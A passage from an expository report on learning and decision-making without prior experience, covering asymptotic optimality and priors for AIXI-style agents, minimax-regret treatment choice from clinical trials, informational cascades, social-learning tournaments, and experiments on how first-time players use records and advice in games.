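Theorists have therefore looked for criteria based on what an agent eventually learns to do. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) compared eight notions of optimality and found that only asymptotic optimality was achievable, nontrivial and independent of the prior. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between the value of its policy and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero over time.

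Whether a sequence shrinks to zero doesn't depend on any finite number of its early terms. In a world where B gives a reward of 1, an agent that takes A a million times and then B for ever is asymptotically optimal, though it has given up 500,000 units of reward. The criterion permits an even greater loss in a world where B leads to 0 for ever. An agent that takes B at the first step loses all later reward, but no policy could do better from then on, so the gap is zero.

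The table applies several criteria to the agent in the example, which does not know whether B pays 1 or 0 for ever.

| Criterion | Requirement | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest value possible in that environment | B if it pays 1, A if it pays 0 |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Either |
| Bayes optimality | The highest expected value under the prior | A at 0.6 to 0.4; B if the probabilities are the other way round |
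| Asymptotic optimality | The gap to the best value still available shrinks to zero | Either |
| Sublinear regret | Total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps | No policy meets it in both environments |

Sublinear regret compares the agent with the best policy from the start, so it counts the loss from falling into a trap. But the agent has a regret of 0.5 a step if it never tries B and B is good, or if it tries B and B is bad. Taking A doesn't reveal whether B is good, so no agent can guarantee sublinear regret here. Leike showed that asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret if the agent can always recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets some minor conditions.

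Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. One remedy, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also recommends, is Thompson sampling. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. In the example, it draws "B pays 1" with a probability of 0.4 each time, so after ten draws it has almost certainly tried B. The agent is asymptotically optimal whichever hypothesis is true, but by its own prior it can expect only 0.4 a step in the long run, when it could get 0.5 by staying with A. Asymptotic optimality can therefore require an act that the agent expects to be worse. Leike and Hutter had a similar reservation about another exploring agent, BayesExp, which must sometimes act in ways it thinks are very likely to reduce its reward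 drastically.

A well-known defence of subjective priors also relies on a limit. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree on which events have probability zero and keep receiving the same evidence, their forecasts of the whole future will become arbitrarily close, except in cases to which both give probability zero. Suppose one person starts with a probability of 0.5 that a coin will land heads and another starts with 0.9. If both have suitably open-minded priors, they might be at 0.500 and 0.504 after 990 tosses with 495 heads.

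The theorem gives no fixed number of tosses after which every such pair must agree, and before the first toss the two people's opinions can be arbitrarily far apart. It also applies only when both people see the same evidence, and agents who act differently don't. Someone who gives "B pays 1" a probability of 0.6 will try B and learn the truth, while the agent in the example keeps taking A. If neither can see the other's results, their opinions about B may never merge.

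### Demski's theory of bounded inductive rationality

Demski later helped to develop a theory of rationality that has no prior over environments. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent with limited computing power that faces a series of decision problems. In each round it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will receive. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

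1. In the limit, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent tests it again and again by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a stated sum between 0 and 1 or a bet on a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, then in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds it must take the bet when the sum is below 1/2 and the sum when it is above 1/2. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 earns about 0.5 on average when the agent tests it, so the agent can't reject it forever. But Oesterheld and colleagues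 note that the agent "need not bet 50-50 'out-of-the-box'".

Neither condition restricts what the agent does in any finite number of rounds. An agent that meets both conditions would still meet them if its first thousand choices and estimates were replaced with arbitrary ones and the later rounds stayed the same. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation in order to have a standard that agents with limited computing power can meet. They add that no theory can give the odds at which one should bet on an unproved mathematical conjecture.

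This is close to a formal version of Demski's milder claim that an agent may make some mistakes, such as refusing a few muggings, before it chooses well. The theory requires more exploration than AIXI does. An agent that always took A, and whose estimates averaged 0.5, would have to test the hypothesis that B yields 1. But the theory doesn't specify when the agent must start.

### Does it follow that any first act is reasonable?

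Every first act is the best one under some universal prior, and criteria that hold in the limit do not exclude any of them. But a particular agent has its own prior, which can give it a reason to prefer one act over others, just as someone who expects snow has a reason to wear a warm coat even though other coats suit other weather.

AIXI's prior usually favours one act over the others. Under a dogmatic prior, exactly one action is optimal. If the agent assigned probability 0.6 to "B leads to 0 for ever" and took B anyway, it would be making a mistake by its own standards. The indifference prior is an exception, because all acts are equally good under it.

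An agent can be asymptotically optimal even if its first act is fatal. This is a poor reason to call the act sensible, because asymptotic optimality is not a test of first acts.

The results do support the weakest reading of Demski's claim, on which an observer can't tell from one act whether an agent is rational.

Demski's stronger claim is more plausible for agents that are still learning how to reason, since they may have no settled prior to be faithful to. To show that boundedly rational inductive agents are possible, Oesterheld and colleagues describe an auction in which hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual one. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. In their example, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Lower-numbered hypotheses can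 therefore bid more at the start, so the agent's first act may depend largely on how someone happened to number the hypotheses, which is hard to call a reason for the act.

### Better priors and a learning phase

One may object that the problem is the bad priors. Nothing suggests that an untried action leads to eternal punishment, so an agent that gives this a probability of 0.6 has a foolish prior. On this view, some first acts are unreasonable because no sensible prior would recommend them.

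It is hard to say what makes a prior sensible before there is any evidence. Simplicity doesn't settle the question, because it depends on the reference machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by considering how easily machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist. One could accept only machines whose programs a trusted machine can run with a short translator, but Leike and Hutter objected that one then has to choose the trusted machine. Requiring a short translator in the other direction isn't much of a safeguard either, since with ε = 0.01 the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the trusted machine's programs. In September 2026, *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* still defined the universal prior relative to a fixed machine.

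A prior can be better in the sense that it gives more weight to the way the world really is, but the untaught agent can't judge its own prior this way. A designer who knows that B is harmless could build an agent with a better prior, and evolution may have done something similar for animals. Cole Wyeth, in *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, accepts that the choice of machine encodes some knowledge and finds this unsurprising. He thinks it is reasonable for an agent to decline to explore when the risk looks too great.

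A teacher could also correct a bad prior after the agent has started. In a supervised learning phase, an operator overrides the agent's choices and makes it try actions it would have avoided. In the example, one step would be enough. If the operator makes the agent take B and it receives 1, this refutes the hypothesis that B leads to 0, and the agent will take B from then on. In Wyeth's version, the agent receives a suitable history of interaction as data, which can correct its misconceptions so that it doesn't have to discover everything for itself.

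An operator who doesn't know what B does takes the same risk as an agent that explores on its own, so the method works best when the teacher already knows. The teaching phase also can't rule out a hypothesis that matches the truth during the lessons and differs only afterwards, such as "B gives a reward of 1 for a thousand steps and 0 afterwards". How seriously the agent should take such a hypothesis depends on its prior. Data that show somebody else taking B will help only if, under the agent's prior, that person's results are evidence about its own.

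## Two buttons that other people have already pressed

Now suppose each button in the room pays 1 with its own probability, which you don't know, and otherwise pays 0. One person has already pressed the left button and another the right, and you saw what each of them got. You may press once. You have had no direct exposure to the problem, but you have the kind of evidence Leong had in mind.

A simple policy is to press the button that paid if only one did, and to toss a fair coin otherwise. Suppose the left button pays with probability p and the right with probability q, where p > q.

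| Left result | Right result | Probability | What you do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − q) | Press left |
| 0 | 1 | q(1 − p) | Press right |
| 1 | 1 | pq | Toss a coin |
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)(1 − q) | Toss a coin |

You press the worse button whenever only the right one paid, and half the time when the results tie. The chance of that is

q(1 − p) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½(1 − p + q) = (1 − d)/2,

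where d = p − q is the gap between the two probabilities. Pressing the worse button costs you d in expected payoff, so your expected regret is d(1 − d)/2. This is largest when d = 1/2, where it equals 1/8. If you had no results and tossed a coin, your expected regret would be d/2, which can be as high as 1/2.

| Gap d | Chance of pressing the worse button | Expected regret, following the results | Expected regret, tossing a coin |
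|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |

The policy works because its mistakes are either small or rare. When the buttons are nearly alike, two results hardly help you tell them apart, but it hardly matters which one you press. The last row shows the original room, where one button always pays and the other never does.

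Following the results has a lower expected regret than the coin for every gap above zero, so it dominates the coin without needing a prior. It does not dominate always pressing left, which has no regret if left is better. Someone who was already sure that left was better could therefore still press it after seeing it fail once. A permissive rule that admits every possible prior would also allow this. But if you had the same opinion of both buttons beforehand, you should now favour the one that paid. For example, if you thought every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely for each button, you should now give the button that paid a 2/3 probability of paying again and the other a 1/3 probability of paying.

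The figure of 1/8 applies to the policy before you see the results. If left paid and right did not, the true probabilities could still be 1% for left and 99% for right, and pressing left would then have a regret of 0.98. Buttons with those probabilities would produce this pair of results only once in 10,000 rooms, so the case adds little to the average. You need a prior to say how likely the case is once you have seen the results.

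### Choosing a treatment once

A patient choosing between two treatments for an illness she will have only once is in much the same position. If the only outcomes are recovery and no recovery, each treatment is like a button that people in a clinical trial have already pressed. Her regret is the chance of recovery she gives up by taking the worse treatment.

The economist Charles Manski has studied this problem since the early 2000s, mostly from the point of view of a planner who treats a whole population. In *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules* (2015), Manski and Tetenov asked how large a trial must be to keep the largest expected regret below some small number ε. They built on the work of Abraham Wald, who in 1950 proposed judging a rule for using data, which this report calls a policy, by its average performance over all the data that might turn up.

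They recommend the empirical success rule, which gives everyone the treatment with the better average result in the trial. The economist Jörg Stoye had proved in 2009 that, for two treatments with equal numbers of patients and yes-or-no outcomes, this rule with an even split on ties minimises the largest regret. So no policy for the two buttons can guarantee a regret below 1/8.

Manski and Tetenov compared this with the common practice of keeping the old treatment unless a statistical test shows the new one to be better at the 5% level. The table gives the number of patients each treatment needs. Its last column comes from a bound Manski proved in 2004. For any outcome measured between 0 and 1, the largest regret with n patients per treatment is at most about 0.43/√n.

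| Largest regret allowed | Follow the better result | Switch only if the 5% test is passed | Enough by Manski's general bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 | 74 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 382 | 205 |
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 | 1,840 |

The first row agrees with the calculation for the buttons, since 1/8 is below 0.15.

The test needs so many more patients because it treats the two mistakes differently. With one patient on each treatment, the new one could look better by luck a quarter of the time even if both cured half of all patients, so no 5% test would let you switch. You would keep the old treatment whatever happened, and your regret could be as high as 1. By the usual standards, a trial meant to detect a difference of 0.10 needs 309 patients per treatment, and even then, applying the test can still leave you with an expected regret of 0.034. Choosing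 whichever treatment did better in the trial lowers that to 0.01 with fewer than half as many patients.

A patient can have good reasons to favour the old treatment. Doctors may have used it for decades and know its rare side effects, which a trial with six patients would probably miss. But a patient who has no such further information about the treatments has no reason to favour the old one.

More options require more evidence. A 1993 trial compared seven treatments for high blood pressure, six drugs and a placebo, and its investigators regarded a difference of 0.15 as clinically important. By Manski and Tetenov's bound, 81 patients per treatment would have been enough to keep the largest regret to 0.15, and the trial had between 178 and 188 per treatment. They later published the argument for a medical audience in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice* (Manski and Tetenov,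 2016), pointing out that statistical power is at most loosely connected to choosing treatments well.

These guarantees also depend on averaging. Suppose you care about the median result instead, and the buttons pay with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. The median payoff is 1 for one button and 0 for the other, so the wrong choice has a regret of 1, but a single result from each will mislead you 49% of the time. As the probabilities get closer together, the expected regret approaches 1/2, which is no better than the coin. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) studies such cases. In one set of its calculations, which fixes the relevant quantile of one treatment in advance, the largest regret from following the trial is never smaller than that of the best rule that ignores the trial.

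### When the results do not transfer

The calculation assumed that the buttons work for you as they worked for the two people before you. Suppose instead that the left button always paid for them and the right never did, but the room is wired to reverse this for you. If you follow their results, you press left and your regret is 1. Choosing by coin flip would give you an expected regret of 1/2.

For any gap d, following people whose odds are the reverse of yours leads you to the worse button with probability (1 + d)/2, so your expected regret is d(1 + d)/2. Seeing more results increases your expected regret, because you become more confident in the wrong button. The reversal harms you only if you don't know about it, since otherwise you can press the button that failed, and your expected regret is again at most 1/8.

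You will usually be somewhere in between. If you think your odds are reversed with probability r, following the results gives an expected regret of (d/2)[1 − d(1 − 2r)]. This is lower than the regret from flipping a coin as long as r is below 1/2. When r is 0.2, the largest expected regret is about 0.21, compared with 0.125 when r is 0.

Patients often have odds that differ from those of the people in a trial. A drug that cures most people may kill someone who is allergic to it. Trials also tend to leave people out, because subjects have to meet certain criteria and agree to take part. Manski and Tetenov consider a population in which a trial could not have recruited some fraction κ, and they assume nothing about how those people respond. Their bound on regret is then

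(1 − κ) × 0.43/√n + κ.

If κ is 10%, the bound never falls below 0.10, however large the trial. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.15, the planner needs 60 patients per treatment instead of the 9 that would otherwise be enough. These figures apply to a planner, who can average over everyone. A patient who knows she belongs to the excluded tenth gets no guarantee.

That is a very cautious assumption. Most people would think that a treatment which works for 60-year-olds probably works for someone of 61, even if nobody over 60 took part in the trial. The trial doesn't establish this, and they infer it from what they already believe about bodies and ageing. Those beliefs play the same role as the similarity weights in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. The dispute over whether other people's winnings should affect your choice in Newcomb's problem is partly about the same inference from their results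 to yours.

You also need to see the results, and the ones you see must not be selected by outcome. Suppose winners talk about the room and losers keep quiet. If 900 people pressed left and 90 won, while 12 pressed right and 10 won, you would hear from nine times as many winners on the left, even though people won 10% of the time on the left and 83% on the right. Somebody might also select the results on purpose. If a button wins one time in ten and its owner lets ten people press it, he will have a winner to introduce to you about 65% of the time.

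Even a complete record can mislead you if the people who pressed one button differed from those who pressed the other. If doctors give a new drug mainly to patients for whom everything else has failed, its record will look poor even if the drug is good. Trials deal with this by assigning treatments at random. In ordinary life people choose for themselves, so an observer has to allow for their reasons.

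### Seeing what people choose but not what they get

Often you can see what other people choose but not how it turns out. You may notice that a couple have moved to the coast but never learn whether they like it there. Abhijit Banerjee worked out what can happen when everyone learns this way, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), independently, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

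Their model applies easily to the room. One button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Visitors come in one at a time. Each gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, independently of the other hints, and can see which buttons earlier visitors pressed but not what they received. Anyone who thinks the buttons are equally good tosses a coin to choose.

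1. The first visitor has only a hint and follows it.
2. The second can work out the first visitor's hint from the button pressed. If the two hints agree, the second visitor follows them. If they conflict, they cancel out and the second visitor tosses a coin.
3. If the first two pressed different buttons, their choices cancel out and the third visitor is in the same position as the first. If both pressed left, the third should press left whatever the third hint is.

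The third visitor should ignore a hint for the right if both earlier visitors pressed left. If left is the good button, the chance that both press left is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. If right is the good button, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. Two presses on the left therefore favour left by about three to one, while a hint for the right favours right by only seven to three. Together, they give a probability of 0.57 that left is the good button.

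The fourth visitor knows that the third would have pressed left anyway, so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and presses left too, as does everyone after that. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, in which people act on what they have seen others do and ignore their own information.

After two visitors, a correct cascade has begun with probability 0.595, a wrong one with probability 0.195, and neither with probability 0.21. If neither has begun, the process starts again with the next two visitors. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten visitors is about 0.04%. The visitors eventually settle on the good button with probability 0.595/0.79, or about 75%, and on the bad one with probability of about 25%.

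So someone who comes in after a thousand people have all pressed left has a 75% chance of being right if they also press left, compared with 70% if they follow a single hint. If the visitors had announced their hints, the majority among the first hundred would be right more than 99.9% of the time. In this room, a single visible payoff would have shown which button was right. This matters for Leong's reply because how much an agent can learn from watching others depends heavily on what it sees of them.

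Each visitor makes the best choice given what they know, including those who end up pressing the bad button for ever. If you went your own way, you would be right less often. The loss arises because later visitors' choices give no new information to the people behind them.

A cascade is also easy to break, because so little information supports it. Suppose that after the thousand presses somebody posts a notice with one more 70% hint, this one favouring right. The shared evidence for left falls from about 3 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. A visitor with a private hint for right should now press right, so people start to follow their own hints again. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this to explain why fashions and political loyalties can last for years and then collapse after a small shock. Thirty years later, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) published a review, *Information Cascades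 and Social Learning*. They describe cascades as an extreme case in which learning stops completely, and note that watching others can also pool information efficiently.

### A tournament for copiers

Copying does much better when the people you copy have been able to find out what works. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Why Copy Others?* with a computer tournament that offered a first prize of €10,000. Entrants submitted 104 strategies for learning in an unfamiliar and changing world.

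The world had 100 possible behaviours, each with its own payoff, most of them low and a few high. From time to time a payoff changed. A simulated population of 100 agents lived in this world, and in each round every agent made one of three moves:

- Innovate: learn the exact payoff of a random behaviour it did not yet know.
- Observe: learn, with some errors, a behaviour that another agent was performing and what it paid.
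- Exploit: perform a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff.

Only the third move earned anything, so learning of either kind used up a round without a payoff. Each agent had a 1/50 chance of dying each round. Those that died were replaced by the offspring of other agents, and agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to be parents. Offspring usually inherited their parent's strategy. A strategy scored well if it made up a large share of the population in the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. The strategies first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed all together under a wide range of conditions.

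The best strategies did nearly all their learning by observing, although most theories at the time predicted that a mixture of innovating and observing would win. The winner, discountmachine, by Dan Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, hardly ever innovated. It gave less weight to older information, since the payoff might have changed, and estimated whether learning more was worth giving up a round of exploiting. Good strategies generally learned in only a few rounds, when payoffs had dropped. Agents that learned for too long before exploiting anything did badly.

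Rendell and colleagues attribute the success of copying to the fact that agents usually perform the best behaviour they know, so an observer sees behaviours that have already been selected. With payoffs distributed as they were in the tournament, the best of three random behaviours has on average 1.83 times the payoff of a single random one. Someone who copies an agent that has tried three behaviours gets the benefit of all three trials in one move. Copying was therefore worthwhile even when the observer learned nothing about the payoff. An agent's choice was good evidence because the agent had seen its own results, whereas visitors in a cascade choose before seeing any results of their own.

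Kevin Laland, one of the organisers, told Science News that social learning "annihilates" learning on one's own. A later analysis of the tournament gives reasons for more caution. In *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) found that copying errors had been an important source of new behaviours. An agent that miscopied picked up a random behaviour, which might be a good one. When the organisers removed these errors, populations that relied more on copying had lower average payoffs (a correlation of −0.30).

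This is related to Rogers' paradox, an older result that *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* discusses. Copying is an easy way to do well while few people do it, but as more people copy, fewer check what works, and copiers may end up no better off than those who learn for themselves. The tournament also left open whom to copy, and *Meta-control of social learning strategies* treats the choice between copying the most successful people and copying the majority as unsolved.

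A later tournament let agents refine behaviours they had learned as well as acquire new ones. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, found that refined behaviours had higher payoffs, but refining did not generally benefit the agents who did it. Strategies that refined selectively did best while behaviours were still improving, and strategies that simply copied did well once others had done a lot of refining. According to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, several research groups have found that people in laboratory experiments copy less than they should to get the highest payoff.

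The tournament's agents lived for about 50 rounds and could drop a behaviour that worked badly, but people who face a one-shot problem cannot. If every visitor to the room presses once and leaves, the people crowded at the left button have had no chance to try the right one and come back. A newcomer to a town can learn a good deal from where the locals eat, since they have probably tried several places. A restaurant full of tourists on their first evening is much weaker evidence, unless the newcomer can ask them afterwards how the food was.

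## People who play a game once: with no record, with a record, or with advice

A newcomer choosing a restaurant only has to find out which one is good. In a game, as economists use the word, your result also depends on what other people choose at the same time, so you have to guess how they will think. Since the 1990s, economists have had people play games they had never seen. Some players had only the rules, some also had a record of what earlier players did, and some had advice from those players.

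### A guessing game

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people each write down a number from 0 to 100. In four sessions, the prize of 20 marks (about $13) went to whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average. The target was half the average in three other sessions and four thirds of the average in another three.

When the target is two thirds of the average choice, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 66.7. If everyone realises this and chooses no more than 66.7, the target can't be above 44.4, and so on down to 0.

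None of the 67 people who played this version chose 0 in the first round, and their average was 36.7. Nagel suggested that people start from 50, the average of random guesses, and take a few steps of reasoning from there. Someone who expects an average of 50 chooses 33, someone who expects others to choose 33 chooses 22, and the next step is 15. When the target was half the average, the steps were 25, 12.5 and 6.25. In both versions, almost half of the first-round choices were close to the first or second step, and at most a tenth were at the third or beyond.

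The best number to choose in the two-thirds sessions was about 25. Someone who worked out the equilibrium and chose 0 would have been far off, because the other players had not reasoned that far. A player needs facts about the other players as well as skill in reasoning.

About 10% of the players chose a number above 67, which is the same kind of mistake as taking option C in the earlier payoff table. Whatever the others do, such a number never does better than 66.7 and sometimes does worse, so choosing it is a mistake even for a player with no information about the others.

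The groups played three more rounds, and after each round they saw everyone's numbers. The median fell each time. In one session with a target of half the average, it went from 17 to 7, then 3, then 2. But most players did not start to reason further ahead. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common choice was still near the second step. Playing earlier rounds had mainly given them a better starting point than 50.

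### Predicting first choices

Nagel's account is a level-k model. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In a variant by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, a player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels.

A level-1 player assigns equal probability to each of the opponent's actions, in effect applying the principle of insufficient reason. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2019) examined how often the level-1 model predicts the most common choice. They used 86 games from earlier laboratory experiments, all with three actions per player. Participants played each game once and did not learn their opponents' choices or their own payoffs until the end of the session.

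In one of these games, a player's payoffs are as follows.

| Your action | Opponent's action 1 | Opponent's action 2 | Opponent's action 3 | Average | Share of players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 35 | 100 | 45 | 34% |
| 2 | 55 | 40 | 20 | 38.3 | 65% |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

A level-1 player takes action 1, but most people took action 2, which has a slightly lower average payoff and no chance of a payoff of 0. Fudenberg and Liang found nine games with this pattern and added risk aversion to the model by raising each payoff to a power α. With α = 0.625, their estimate from the laboratory games, the averages become about 9.0 for action 1 and 9.6 for action 2, so the model predicts action 2.

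They then collected choices online in two new sets of games. In one set, the payoffs were random. For the other, they trained an algorithm to recognise games in which people would depart from the risk-averse level-1 rule, and kept only those. The table gives the share of games in which each rule predicted the most common choice.

| Rule | 86 laboratory games | 200 random games | 200 games selected against level-1 |
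|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Choose an action that belongs to a Nash equilibrium | 42% | 57% | 43% |
| Level-1 | 72% | 87% | 36% |
| Level-1 with risk aversion | 79% | 92% | 38% |

In the last set of games, people more often chose an action that was part of an equilibrium better for both players than any other. A rule predicting this choice was right in 65% of those games. So people don't ignore their opponents' payoffs, though in many games they choose as if they did.

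In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) studied ten kinds of game that people played only once. Each had one version in which people behaved much as equilibrium theory predicts, and another, with different payoffs, in which they did not.

One was a matching game. The row player chose Top or Bottom, and the column player chose Left or Right. The row player got 80 cents for a match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and 40 cents otherwise, and the column player got the reverse. Top and Bottom were about equally popular, as the theory predicts. Goeree and Holt then raised the row player's payoff for Top and Left to 320 cents. In equilibrium, row players should still choose Top half the time, because the column players' payoffs had not changed and only an even split keeps them indifferent between Left and Right. But 96% chose Top. Most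 column players seem to have expected this, since 84% chose Right. Given those choices, Top was still the better option for row players, paying about 85 cents on average compared with about 74 for Bottom.

Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2025), collecting over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 computer-generated games. A neural network predicted the choices better than the leading theories did. According to their analysis, how well people respond to others, and how far they reason about them, depends on how complicated the game is.

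### What first-time players already know

These results show that most people who have never played a game find the same option more attractive, because of something in the payoffs or in what they expect others to do. They had no record of the game, but they did have priors, which were similar enough for researchers to predict the most common choice.

The results are weaker evidence about Demski's untaught agent, because people bring a lot of earlier experience to their first choice in a new game. The students knew how averages work and roughly how other students think, and many had presumably played other games of bluff and competition. Fudenberg and Liang's online participants also played fifteen games in a row, so by the last one they had some practice with such tables, even though they had seen no results.

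A common choice also isn't necessarily a good one. In the game in the table, a third of the players took action 1, and they may have had different expectations from the rest or been more willing to take a risk. Someone who sees only their choice can't tell whether it was reasonable, as with the man who turns down the bet on a horse.

### Playing repeatedly without seeing any results

Players who see the results of each round gain both information and practice. Weber (2003) separated the two in *'Learning' with no feedback in a competitive guessing game* by having people play repeatedly without telling them what anyone had chosen or who had won. Their guesses still moved towards the equilibrium.

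They had received no new facts about the other players, so the change must have come from their own thinking. Choosing again may have made them reconsider the problem and reason one step further, or they may have expected the others to do so and lowered their numbers in response. Rick and Weber (2010), in *Meaningful learning and transfer of learning in games played repeatedly without feedback*, later studied whether people apply what they learn this way to other games.

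This fits Demski's view that an agent can get better at a problem by thinking, which becomes important in the mugging. But players who don't see results can't check their thinking. Someone who reasons all the way to 0 while everyone else stays near 30 will do worse than before. Whether more thought helps players win depends on what the others are doing, which they can learn only from observation or testimony.

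### One player after another

In experiments by the economists Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher, each person played a game once and then advised a successor. *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2000) reports their results for the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players choose 1 or 2 without communicating and get nothing unless they choose the same number.

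| | Column player chooses 1 | Column player chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses 1 | Row 150, column 50 | Both 0 |
| Row player chooses 2 | Both 0 | Row 50, column 150 |

Both players want to agree, but the row player would rather agree on 1 and the column player on 2. After playing, each person recommended a number to the next player in the same role and wrote a message explaining it. Each player earned their own payoff plus half of their successor's, so they had a reason to give good advice. Players knew that their opponent had also received advice, but couldn't see what it was.

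Schotter and Sopher ran 81 successive pairs, or generations, in which players had both advice and the full record of earlier choices and payoffs. They also started two other lines from the 52nd generation. In one, which ran for 80 more generations, players received advice but could see only the previous generation's result. In the other, which ran for 66 more, players could see the full record but received no advice.

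Players who had both advice and the full record chose the same number more than half the time. Players without advice did so less than a third of the time. Taking away most of the record while keeping the advice made little difference.

Players without advice could see everything their predecessors had done, yet they coordinated surprisingly rarely. If both had tossed fair coins, they would have agreed more often, half the time. The game also has an equilibrium in which each player chooses their own favourite number with probability 3/4, which would produce agreement 2 × (3/4) × (1/4) = 37.5% of the time. Perhaps the record contained enough successes of both kinds for each player to see it as support for their own favourite. A recommendation to choose 2 is less open to interpretation, although the players on the two sides might still receive conflicting advice.

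These percentages are uncertain because each treatment had only one line of generations. Each pair's choices could affect all the later ones, so the 66 generations were not independent tests. Even with advice, players may have done only a little better than if they had flipped coins.

Advice also sustained habits that did not help the players. Schotter and Sopher observed conventions that lasted several generations and then disappeared, and some behaviour that persisted for a long time although it worked badly. A player with only one turn has little chance to find out that the advice is out of date.

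The effect of advice depends on the game. When Ananish Chaudhuri and colleagues had people decide how much to contribute to a common fund, advice from earlier players led to higher contributions and less free-riding. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Schotter and Sopher (2007) studied advice in this game in *Advice and behavior in intergenerational ultimatum games*. According to Kocher, Sutter and Wakolbinger (2007), in *The Impact of Naïve Advice and Observational Learning in Beauty-contest Games*, offers were lower and rejections more frequent with advice and observation. So two players who each follow advice meant to get them a better deal can both end up with nothing.

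### Why advice may help more than a record

Kocher and colleagues compared advice with a record in Nagel's guessing game. They had 96 students play in groups of three for four rounds, with a prize of €7 in each round for the number closest to two thirds of the group's average. A control group of 33 played without help and afterwards wrote advice for later players. In some later groups, one member saw the control group's average number and average target for each round. In others, one member received four randomly chosen advice sheets.

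The advice varied in quality. For the first round, the sheets recommended 27, 13.5, 0 and 30. One included advice to raise the number from round to round, though players tend to lower it. The record was based on more people and was easier to interpret. It gave an average of 32.9 for the first round, from which a player could calculate that the best number was about 18.8. This is less than two thirds of 32.9 because a player's own number affects the average in a group of three.

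| Player | Average first number | Average earnings over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the record | 22.6 | €11.76 |
| The others in those groups | 39.0 | €8.16 |
| With advice | 18.0 | €17.03 |
| The others in those groups | 35.2 | €5.48 |

In the first round, when the players were new to the game, those with the record or advice earned more than those with neither. Players with advice also earned far more than the others over all four rounds. Players with the record had no significant advantage after the first round.

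Kocher and colleagues found in a simulation that players with the record would have earned more by copying the earlier targets. None of these players copied the first target exactly, and in the later rounds they seem to have focused too much on the record and too little on how quickly their own group's numbers were falling.

Players with advice earned more on average than they would have by following the first-round number on any single sheet. Following the sheet that recommended 0 would have earned them the least, even though 0 is the equilibrium. Kocher and colleagues suggest that four conflicting opinions made people think harder and form their own view. If so, the advice helped partly by giving them practice in reasoning about the game, and not all of it had to be true to help.

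The experiment was small, with 11 groups given the record and 10 given advice, and the difference in earnings between players with the record and players with advice was not statistically significant. Everyone with advice saw the same four sheets, and a different four might have helped less, especially if they had all recommended 0.

### Following words more than actions

A recommendation can contain information that an action doesn't, such as the reasons for it. Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, designed a task in which recommendations and actions should be equally informative. Eight people each had a private number drawn at random between −10 and 10, and took turns betting on whether the sum of all eight numbers was positive (A) or negative (B). A correct bet earned $2.

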